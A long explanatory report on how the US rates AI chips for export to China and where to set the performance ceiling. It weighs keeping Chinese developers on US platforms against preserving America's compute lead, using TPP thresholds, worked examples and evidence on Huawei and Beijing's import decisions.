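# Setting a performance ceiling for AI chips exported to China

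## How AI chips are rated and licensed for export

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a government licence to ship the most powerful artificial-intelligence chips to China, and for most of that time its policy has been to deny those licences. Exporters may ship less powerful chips, some of them under conditions. The level of performance that separates the two groups is the export ceiling, and policymakers disagree about where to set it. Some want it high enough that Chinese developers keep building on US-designed chips and the software that runs on them (above all CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform), yet low enough that those developers do not catch up with their American rivals. Setting a ceiling requires choosing which property of a chip to measure and having a legal process that uses the measurement to decide whether the chip may be exported.

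### What the chips do

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. During inference, the finished model responds to requests with its weights fixed. Nearly all the arithmetic in both involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and AI chips perform many of these multiplications at once.

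Three speeds matter in an AI chip. Computing speed is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can perform each second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data move between the chip and its attached memory. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips.

Computing speed typically limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from IFP, a Washington think tank. A model first processes the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Engineers call this mismatch between computing speed and memory bandwidth the "memory wall". *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide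 to the controls from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes it as a problem for training too.

Some arithmetic makes the point concrete. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, so it can read those weights about 69 times a second, and a single user can get at most about 69 tokens a second from it. The older H100, at 3.35 terabytes per second, can manage 48. The H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for China, has 4 terabytes per second and can manage 57, although its computing speed is less than a sixth of the H100's. (Commercial services answer many users in a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Total output is then much higher, and computing speed counts for more.)

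Interconnect bandwidth matters because no single chip can train a leading model. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which must keep sharing partial results and updated weights. Nvidia sells the H200 in groups of eight with very fast links between them, and its later Blackwell chips in groups of up to 72. IFP found that most training does not need the larger group. The H200 is at the greatest disadvantage when it runs large "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their weights, for users who want quick replies. Industry experts told IFP that Blackwells deliver 2.5 to 5 times as much performance per dollar for that work as H200s in groups of eight.

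### Total processing performance

A chip's computing speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The common number formats are FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but lowers precision. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8.

To put such figures on one scale, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, multiplies speed by bit length. The result is total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

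TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. A datasheet figure already includes that doubling. For the H200 in FP16, the rating is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 989.5 × 16, which equals 15,832. In FP8, the chip has half the bit length but twice the speed, so the rating is still 15,832 (1,979 × 8).

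BIS adds the ratings of all the processing units on a chip. If different formats give different totals, it uses the highest. This rule made little difference for the H200 but makes a large one for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip from 2025. The B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 13,500 trillion in FP4, which is three times as many operations at half the bit length. Its FP8 speed would give it a TPP of 36,000, but its FP4 speed raises its rating to 54,000. The B300's TPP is therefore 3.4 times the H200's, although it is only 2.3 times as fast on FP8 work.

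IFP therefore warns that TPP can mislead when used to compare chips of different generations. In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading developer using the extra FP4 speed to train large models. For inference, H200s can already get much of FP4's benefit by storing weights in FP4 and doing the arithmetic in FP8. IFP expected the use of FP4 to grow, which would make the TPP ratio a fairer comparison.

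Datasheets are a second source of error. Recent Nvidia chips can skip part of the work when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, a condition called structured sparsity. Manufacturers often advertise the resulting speed, which is about double, but BIS counts only the "dense" speed, without this shortcut. Many published tables mix the two. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites an Nvidia presentation that gave the B200, another Blackwell chip, 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second with sparsity; IFP's dense figure for the version in Nvidia's GB200 system is 10,000. Readers can check any table of TPP values by looking up the H200, which will be listed at about 31,700 instead of 15,800 if the compiler used sparse speeds.

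Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. BIS counts only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern factories make. Making a chip smaller does not by itself lower its performance density. For example, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) describes the B30A, a chip that Nvidia reportedly planned for China, as half a B300, with one logic die instead of two and four stacks of memory instead of eight. Its TPP would be half the B300's, but its performance density would be the same.

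*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced exact definitions of the two bandwidths. Memory bandwidth, which BIS calls "total DRAM bandwidth", covers all traffic between the chip and its working memory, whether or not the memory is in the same package. Interconnect bandwidth covers traffic in both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs, except links to other chips in the same package. Traffic to memory that the chip reaches over the interconnect counts toward only one of the two bandwidths.

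### The main US chips

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| AMD MI325X | below 21,000 | below 6.5 | on sale by January 2026 |
| Nvidia B30A | about 30,000 | 4.0 | none; reported in 2025 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 8.0 | 2025 |

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because they use the same logic die and differ only in memory. The entry for the MI325X, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, lists upper limits because BIS names the chip only as an example of one that falls below them.

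The range for the B300 reflects two versions of the chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, a specification page from a chip-research firm, lists 13,500 trillion dense FP4 operations per second for the version in eight-chip servers, which gives a rating of 54,000. IFP lists 15,000 trillion for the version in Nvidia's larger GB300 system, which gives 60,000. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's research note, also gives 60,000. Ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues report imply about 56,000. The difference doesn't affect whether the chip may be exported to China, but it changes any estimate of the gap between American and Chinese hardware by about a tenth.

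The B300 is also no longer Nvidia's newest design. By November 2026 the company's leading chip family was Rubin, two generations ahead of the H200, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### From control threshold to ceiling

BIS publishes a control threshold, and any chip that reaches it needs a licence before export to China. The exporter applies to BIS, which decides under a published review policy. The policy may be a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses unless there is an exceptional reason to approve, or case-by-case review, which means it judges each application on its merits. BIS can therefore change what China can buy by changing the review policy, without moving the threshold.

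The thresholds date from October 2023, and Del Sozzo and colleagues list the same ones in their account of the 2025 rules. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, whatever its size. It also needs one if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2, or if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS also created a licence exception for the less dense of the controlled data-centre chips, which lets exporters notify the bureau instead of applying for a licence.

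The H20 falls below these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, so only the density limit of 3.2 could apply. A chip with that TPP stays below 3.2 if its silicon covers more than 740 square millimetres, as the H20's does. IFP notes that Nvidia designed the H20 to comply. The government later required a licence for it anyway.

The H200 is far above all of these thresholds, with a TPP more than three times the 4,800 figure and almost ten times the 1,600 figure. Until January 2026, BIS was therefore almost certain to refuse a licence to export it. BIS then moved to case-by-case review for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided the exporter meets conditions on matters such as US supply and independent testing. The control thresholds did not change, so the effective ceiling is now more than four times the TPP at which every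 data-centre chip needs a licence. The B30A would meet the memory bandwidth limit but exceed the TPP limit, and the B300 exceeds both.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that when the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could export to China, the B300 had 23.6 times its TPP. After the US government agreed to H200 sales, the ratio fell to 3.54. These ratios compare single chips and don't account for the number of chips China can obtain or the chips it makes itself.

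The main rules came in four steps:

- In October 2022, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau first restricted AI chips for China, using a test that combined computing speed with interconnect bandwidth.
- In October 2023 it dropped the interconnect test, which Nvidia had designed chips to pass, and added performance density.
- In January 2026 it opened case-by-case review to the H200 and comparable chips.
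- In November 2026 it extended the licence requirement to chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that give companies with headquarters in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The controls also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Even before the November 2026 rule, exporters needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a law-firm briefing.

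US approval does not guarantee a sale. By November 2026 the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but Beijing was restricting imports of the chip to steer buyers towards domestic processors. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not say why.

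## The two aims and when one ceiling can serve both

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the best-known account of what a ceiling is for on July 15, 2025, just after the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. He told CNBC that the US should sell enough that Chinese "developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). The US was holding back its three best chips, he said, and "fourth best is where we've come out". According to Quartz's longer account of the interview, he added that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, so the US wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build".

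The first aim is for Chinese developers to keep choosing US platforms (US-designed chips and the software written for them) when they could choose Chinese ones. Sales figures alone can't show whether a policy achieves this. For example, a company might buy Nvidia chips only because Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has sold out, and move its code to Huawei's software as soon as it can. Its purchases would add to Nvidia's revenue without serving this aim.

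The second aim is to keep the gap between Chinese and American developers from closing. Officials differ on how wide a gap they want. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". China could come very close to parity while still meeting that standard. By contrast, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), called for an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap" in total computing power in a letter to Lutnick on August 25, 2025 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

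### Three meanings of "gap"

The gap can mean the difference in performance between individual chips, in total compute between the two countries, or in quality between the AI models their developers produce. A ceiling directly affects only the first.

The Trump administration usually bases its arguments on performance per chip. Officials justified the H200 decision partly on the grounds that the chip lags Nvidia's latest products by 18 months, according to a Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives (2025). Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that the US was not selling China its best chips "under any circumstance", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). But a buyer with slower chips can often make up the difference by buying more of them. IFP estimates that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training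 clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more, and expects the Chinese government to cover part of the extra cost.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) defines aggregate compute as a country's stock of AI processors, each weighted by its effectiveness, and puts the US lead at roughly 10 to 1. The total depends heavily on what the analyst counts. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, credits China with about a quarter of global data-centre computing capacity and the US with 44%, which implies a lead of less than 2 to 1. AI Frontiers' measure is more relevant to a policy on AI chips because it counts AI processors specifically. Chinese companies also rent US chips in other countries, which a count of chips on Chinese soil would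 miss. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports an IFP estimate that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

Model quality follows compute only loosely, because developers can make up for some missing hardware with better methods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower interconnect that Nvidia made for China. But developers need compute for more than their finished models. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, and less for training or running its public models. A Chinese laboratory might therefore match a particular American model and still run fewer experiments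 and serve fewer customers. Export rules can't set the quality of a model, so Moolenaar and others who want to preserve the gap use aggregate compute as a stand-in.

A ceiling can hold the per-chip gap constant while the compute gap shrinks. Suppose the US always permits chips with half the performance of its best one. The best chip improves by about 60% a year, close to the long-run rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips. American buyers take a million of the best chips each year. Chinese buyers take 200,000 of the permitted chips in the first year, 500,000 in the second and a million in the third. In arbitrary units of performance, and leaving out China's own chips:

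| Year | Best US chip | Permitted chip | Per-chip gap | Compute added in US (millions) | Compute added in China (millions) | Ratio of added compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 to 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 2 to 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 26 | 13 | 2 to 1 | 26 | 13 | 2 to 1 |

Exports of the half-speed B30A would have had much the same effect. The Institute for Progress estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the US would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. With B30A sales, it would obtain less than 4 times as much, and in the most aggressive scenario, in which other US companies also sold comparable chips, China would obtain slightly more than the US.

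### The two conditions

The first aim puts a floor under the performance of the permitted chip. A Chinese buyer will prefer it to the best domestic chip if it does at least as much useful work for the money, plus something extra to cover the risk that one of the two governments later cuts off supply:

x ≥ (m × k × d) / s

Here x is the performance of the permitted chip and d is that of the best Chinese chip available in volume. The price ratio k is the US chip's price divided by the Chinese chip's. The factor s is how much more useful work the buyer gets from each unit of rated performance on the US chip, thanks to better software and reliability. The risk premium m is 1 for a buyer with no worries about supply and 1.25 for one who wants 25% more work for the same money.

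The second aim puts an upper limit on the same chip:

C + N × x ≤ f × A, or x ≤ (f × A − C) / N

C is the aggregate compute that China has from all other sources, N is the number of permitted chips sold, A is America's aggregate compute, and f is the largest fraction of A that US policymakers will accept. One ceiling can serve both aims when the floor is no higher than the limit:

(m × k × d) / s ≤ (f × A − C) / N

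Some of these terms can be roughly estimated. IFP found that the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832, has about 32% more computing speed than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, and about 16% more speed per dollar. These figures imply that the 910C's TPP is about 12,000 and that the H200 costs about 14% more, so k is about 1.14. IFP also describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, but does not give a single number for this. If s is 1.2 and buyers see no political risk, the floor is 12,000 × 1.14 / 1.2, or 11,400 TPP, which is well below the H200's TPP.

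Some invented round numbers illustrate the limit. If the US has compute equal to 20 million H200s, China has the equivalent of 1.2 million, and US policymakers will accept a Chinese total of 10% of the US total, or 2 million, then China could add up to the equivalent of 800,000 H200s.

| Chips sold | Risk premium | Floor (TPP) | Limit (TPP) | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | none | 11,400 | 12,700 | narrow |
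| 1,000,000 | 25% | 14,250 | 12,700 | none |
| 500,000 | 25% | 14,250 | 25,300 | wide |

With a million chips, even a modest risk premium leaves no workable ceiling. Halving the number sold makes one possible again, but the government can't always solve the problem by selling fewer chips, because the first aim also requires enough chips for a large share of Chinese developers to work on. Suppose that all of China's existing compute came from Chinese chips and that keeping developers on US platforms meant supplying half the country's total compute. The US would have to sell the equivalent of 1.2 million H200s, but the second condition allows only 800,000. Changing the performance of each chip wouldn't help, because the shortfall is in total compute.

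Nvidia can lower the floor by cutting its price, and the US government can raise it by charging a fee. If Nvidia passed the government's entire 25% charge on H200 sales on to buyers, the floor would rise by as much as it does with a 25% risk premium. ITIF supported the sales but opposed the fee, arguing that it undermined their purpose.

Single-chip comparisons may also put the floor too low. Huawei links 384 of its 910Cs into one system, CloudMatrix, to compete with Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwells. Buyers choosing between whole systems may find Huawei's offer better than they would expect from the 910C's specifications. Bloomberg reported that this comparison of systems helped motivate the H200 decision.

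Controls on chipmaking equipment widen the range. They lower the floor by holding down the performance of the best Chinese chip, and they raise the limit by holding down China's output. For this reason, Phillips-Robins argues that selling Nvidia chips to win customers from Huawei would work best alongside tighter equipment controls. ITIF, which opposes broad restrictions on chips, also favours controlling the equipment. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, forecasts that Huawei's output of AI computing power will fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. If so, the room for exports under a fixed fraction will grow.

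The risk premium is the hardest term to estimate, and both governments have given buyers reasons to raise it. The US suspended H20 sales in April 2025 and restored them that summer. China's internet regulator then suggested that Nvidia's chips might contain tracking and remote-shutdown technology, which Nvidia denied (Kurtenbach 2025, *'It's up to, of course, the United States government'*). Lutnick also made the first aim harder to achieve by the way he announced it. Some senior Chinese leaders found his word "addicted" insulting, and Beijing stepped up its push away from foreign chips, according to a Financial Times report that OODA Loop summarised.

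A government can also overrule the buyer. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. While Beijing enforces such a ban, the workable range is empty, however much Chinese companies want the chips.

### Where the main positions differ

Most of the disagreement is about three of these terms: how much compute China may have as a fraction of America's, whether the US can control the number of chips, and how large an advantage Chinese buyers need.

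The administration defends selling older chips to China mainly as a way to compete with Huawei. On the day of Lutnick's interview, David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the US should take market share from Huawei (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* interprets the decision to allow the H200 but not Blackwells as a compromise between supporting Nvidia's market share and protecting the US lead in AI.

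Lutnick's version uses two different measures. "Fourth best" is a place in the US product line, while "one step ahead" depends on what China can make. The two give the same answer only if the fourth-best US chip happens to be slightly better than Huawei's best. Officials disagreed on whether the H20 was ahead of Chinese chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2025 that Huawei and others "already have an equivalent chip", a claim that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) disputed. If Bessent was right, a nervous buyer had little reason to choose the H20 beyond its software. The administration then approved a chip almost six times as powerful, and within days Sacks said China was rejecting that one too because it wanted semiconductor independence.

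In his letter, Moolenaar proposed setting the ceiling relative to Chinese chips instead of American ones. The US would sell only chips that are at most a marginal improvement on the best chip China can make at commercial scale, and would hold China's aggregate compute to 10% of America's. Selling even moderately better chips, he argued, would help Chinese companies compete with US cloud providers and AI laboratories. He thought a small margin would be enough because Chinese developers had no viable alternative, and he cited press reports that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips. In terms of the first condition, he was relying on a large software and reliability advantage and a small risk premium. AI Frontiers goes further, proposing to match Chinese chips without exceeding them and to aim for a US compute lead of 8 or 9 to 1. Under that plan, buyers would have to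 choose American chips for their software, reliability and price alone.

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at CFR, rejects the search for a workable ceiling. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written after the January 2026 rule, he concluded that no policy could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective" of national security, and recommended denying China all AI chips. He argued that the rule's volume cap was far too loose and that its safeguards would fail. For example, exporters must certify that Chinese buyers will keep the military from using the chips, but the Commerce Department has few ways to prove a certification false. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also judged the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable.

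This is a strong argument against rules on who uses the chips inside China, but a weaker one against a limit on how many are exported, which officials can check before the chips ship. Phillips-Robins points out that the Commerce Department can write a quantity and an expiry date into each licence and revoke it at any time. He thinks the US would stay well ahead if it exported a few hundred thousand H200s, partly because many would replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad. But the government would have to keep to its own limit, and CNAS notes that the administration can change the rule or approve exports above the threshold whenever it likes.

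McGuire gives the first aim little weight and describes the benefit of sales as modest gains for a few chip companies. In *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a CFR colleague writing alongside Horowitz, doubts that the aim can be achieved for long. She thinks Beijing buys American chips now to learn from them and do without them later.

ITIF gives the first aim the most weight. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that US chipmakers need worldwide sales to pay for their next generation of products, and that shutting them out of China gives the market to Chinese rivals. ITIF also worries less about the second condition because it believes China already has surplus computing capacity and can compete without H200s. IFP disagrees about the effect on rivals. It argues that Chinese factories cannot meet domestic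 demand, so Huawei will sell what it makes in any case, and US chips will add to China's compute without displacing Huawei's.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) quantifies the revenue argument with a scenario in which US companies lose all $77 billion of their annual chip sales to China but still spend 17.7% of revenue on research and development. Their research budgets would fall by about $14 billion in the first year, from $56 billion. But the scenario covers all semiconductors, from memory to sensors. Bloomberg Intelligence put potential H200 sales in China at $10 billion a year. At the same 17.7%, losing those sales would cut research spending by about $1.8 billion, or 3% of the industry's total.

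Even that loss would occur only if Nvidia could not sell the same production capacity elsewhere. In November 2026, when the US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's Colette Kress expected no effect on total revenue because the company had a backlog of orders for its advanced chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). ITIF's argument would be stronger if that backlog cleared and Nvidia had chips to spare.

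## Whether access to US chips keeps Chinese developers on US platforms

The argument that chip sales will keep Chinese developers on US platforms has four premises:

- Developers stay on the platform for which they have already written their software.
- US chips sold in China take sales from Chinese chipmakers.
- The Chinese government lets its companies buy US chips.
- Chinese dependence on those chips gives the US government influence or information that it can use.

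Events since 2025 support the premise about software, at least for training, but count against the other three premises. Chinese factories sell all the AI chips they can make, Beijing rations American chips, and Washington has changed its export rules so often that Chinese buyers plan for the next cutoff.

### What ties developers to CUDA

CUDA includes a compiler, debugging tools, and libraries of ready-made code for the operations that AI models use most. Few developers call it directly. Most write in PyTorch, an open-source framework that turns each step of a model into calls to Nvidia's libraries. The same PyTorch program can in principle run on any chip whose maker supplies equivalent libraries. Huawei offers a set called CANN for its Ascend AI chips, with an adapter that connects CANN to PyTorch.

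Moving from Nvidia chips to Ascend is difficult when a developer's code goes beyond the standard libraries. Leading developers write their own kernels, small programs that run on the chip, to speed up the slowest parts of a model. A kernel written for an Nvidia chip depends on how that chip arranges its memory and arithmetic units, so engineers have to write a new one for Ascend. DeepSeek went further than most when it trained V3 on H800s. According to its technical report, it set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks to move data between chips, and tuned some of the code in PTX, a language one level below CUDA. This was partly to compensate for the slow interconnect that US rules had imposed on the H800, so in this case the export controls tied a Chinese developer's code more closely to Nvidia's hardware.

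Besides moving its code, a team that switches chips has to check that training remains stable, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. It also has to learn how a cluster of thousands of unfamiliar chips fails. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of Chinese commentary on the H200, Wang and Delach found the business press warning that CUDA's large developer community and the cost of switching away from CUDA put domestic chipmakers at a structural disadvantage.

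An example with invented numbers suggests that the largest cost of switching to Ascend is extra hardware. Suppose a company with $1 billion of AI chips has 100 engineers, at $300,000 each, spend a year moving its software to Ascend. That costs $30 million, or 3% of the price of the hardware. If the chips last four years and the company loses three months to failed runs, it wastes another $63 million. If Nvidia's better software and reliability also give it 1.2 times as much useful work per unit of rated performance, as in the previous section's example, the company needs $1.2 billion of Ascend chips to do the same work, assuming equal prices per rated unit. It pays the extra $200 million again with each new cluster.

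The engineering cost of switching platforms is about the same for a small cluster as for a large one, so ByteDance can afford it far more easily than a start-up can. The recurring loss is larger than the engineering cost, but it shrinks as Huawei's software improves.

The best-known attempt to switch to Chinese chips failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1 that January. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference.

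Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, reportedly trained GLM-5, a large model released in February 2026, entirely on Huawei chips. Zhipu had more reason than most to persist because the US had put it on an export blacklist a year earlier, which in effect bars American companies from selling it chips at any level of performance. If the reports are right, a capable team can leave CUDA when it has to, though one success doesn't show that leaving was easy.

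Inference is easier to move to another platform than training, because a company that runs a finished model needs to port and tune only the code that produces answers, and can then use it for months. Nvidia also faces much more competition in inference, and several big Chinese companies, including Baidu, make their own inference chips, according to Freifeld, Cherney and Mo (2026), in *Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales*. Open models also move between platforms after release. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia listed GLM among the leading models that run on its chips, alongside DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. A developer's choice of training chip therefore doesn't determine which chips its users will buy.

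Chinese developers still prefer US platforms for training after several years of export controls. IFP wrote in December 2025 that they trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips. They also appear to have used Blackwells, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. Researchers found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models that suggest training on Blackwells, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. This evidence is circumstantial, but it agrees with earlier claims by US officials about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

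This supports the software premise but weakens the case for a higher ceiling. If developers keep using CUDA on smuggled chips, older chips and chips they rent abroad, legal sales of better chips may do little more to keep them on it. The case for sales would be stronger if the US closed those routes, because developers would then have to choose between licensed American chips and Ascend chips.

### Whether imports replace Chinese chips

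An American chip takes a sale from Huawei only if Huawei had a chip to sell. Let D be the number of chips that Chinese buyers want at current prices, H the number that Chinese companies can make, and N the number of imports, all in units of equal performance. Then:

Chinese sales displaced = N − (D − H), or zero if that is negative

Suppose buyers want 1.5 million chips and Chinese companies can make 600,000, leaving a shortfall of 900,000. Imports of 500,000 would displace no Chinese chips and would raise China's total from 600,000 to 1.1 million. Imports of 1.2 million would first fill the shortfall and then displace 300,000 Chinese chips.

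IFP objects to the sales because, it argues, China makes far too few AI chips for imports to displace any of them. It expected Chinese output in 2026 to be only 1% to 2% of American output. Huawei's statements fit this view. The company says it outsells Nvidia in China, which is easy to believe now that Nvidia sells so few data-centre chips there, but it also admits that it can't meet domestic demand.

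Chinese AI companies are short of computing power. According to an essay from the Asia Society, a New York research and cultural organisation, Zhipu had to cut daily new sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of their earlier level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. By the end of October 2026, sellers on mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Much higher memory prices worldwide probably explain part of the rise, but buyers with enough good Chinese chips would have little reason to pay that much.

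The opposing argument is that importing US chips would reduce what Huawei learns from its customers and what it can afford to invest. Wang and Delach describe this as one of the clearest themes in Chinese commentary, which holds that imports would undermine domestic chipmakers just when they need scale, deployment experience and user feedback. Nvidia (2026) made a similar argument to investors in its filing for the quarter ending July 26, 2026, saying that its effective exclusion from China had helped competitors build "larger developer and customer ecosystems" with which to challenge it worldwide. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the Chinese commentators who share it want the opposite policy, so it deserves some weight.

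The two arguments could both be right if Huawei would sell every chip it makes with or without H200 imports, but to different customers. With plenty of H200s available, DeepSeek and ByteDance would train on those, and Huawei's chips would go to government offices and state-owned companies. Huawei would have the same revenue but lose the customers most likely to find faults in its software and help fix them, as in its failed work with DeepSeek. US sales could therefore slow the development of Ascend's software without reducing the number of Ascends in use. Nobody has measured this effect, and the sales would definitely increase Chinese computing power.

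The argument about investment is weaker, because Huawei and its suppliers depend on more than revenue from private customers. Wang and Delach put Beijing's support for the chip industry at as much as $70 billion. They also report that officials have considered attaching a quota of domestic chips to every H200 order, so that each import would also create a sale for a Chinese chipmaker. IFP expects procurement mandates to sustain demand for Huawei's chips whatever the US does.

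Some defenders of sales say that export controls gave China its reason to build an AI chip industry. The Asia Society essay replies that Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips, and that the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse hardware at a critical time. It also warns that H200 sales to China could free scarce Huawei chips for export to other countries. Huawei would then be winning developers abroad, which would work against the aim of keeping developers on US platforms.

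Displacement will become more plausible if Chinese factories catch up with demand. The shortfall D − H would then shrink, and the same number of imported chips would begin to reduce Huawei's sales. But Beijing decides how many chips may enter the country, and it has the strongest reason to block them once domestic chips can do the same work.

### What Beijing has let companies buy

Before the US controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Even the cut-down H20 sold well while both governments allowed it. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending April 27, 2025, about 12% of its data-centre revenue, although the US began requiring a licence before the quarter ended. The company then took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and orders it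 no longer expected to use.

The US policy reversal that summer did not restore Nvidia's H20 sales in China. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's results for the quarter to July 27, 2025 included no H20 revenue from China. Nvidia told investors that, by February 2026, the licences the US began granting in August 2025 had produced only about $60 million in revenue. According to IFP, Chinese regulators had meanwhile banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another cut-down Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives.

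IFP expected the H200 to fare better because China had no competing chip and, in December 2025, no restrictions on buying it. Beijing's treatment of the H200 has been less consistent than its ban on the H20. In January 2026, customs officials told agents that the chip could not enter China, but that month Beijing also gave preliminary approval to ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek to import it. Wang and Delach put the number of chips approved for the first three companies at 400,000.

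In March, Freifeld and colleagues quoted a source as saying that Beijing had licensed many customers, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company was restarting production. But in mid-May, Khaleej Times reported that Nvidia had not delivered any chips. The US licences allowed each approved company up to 75,000 chips, but the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

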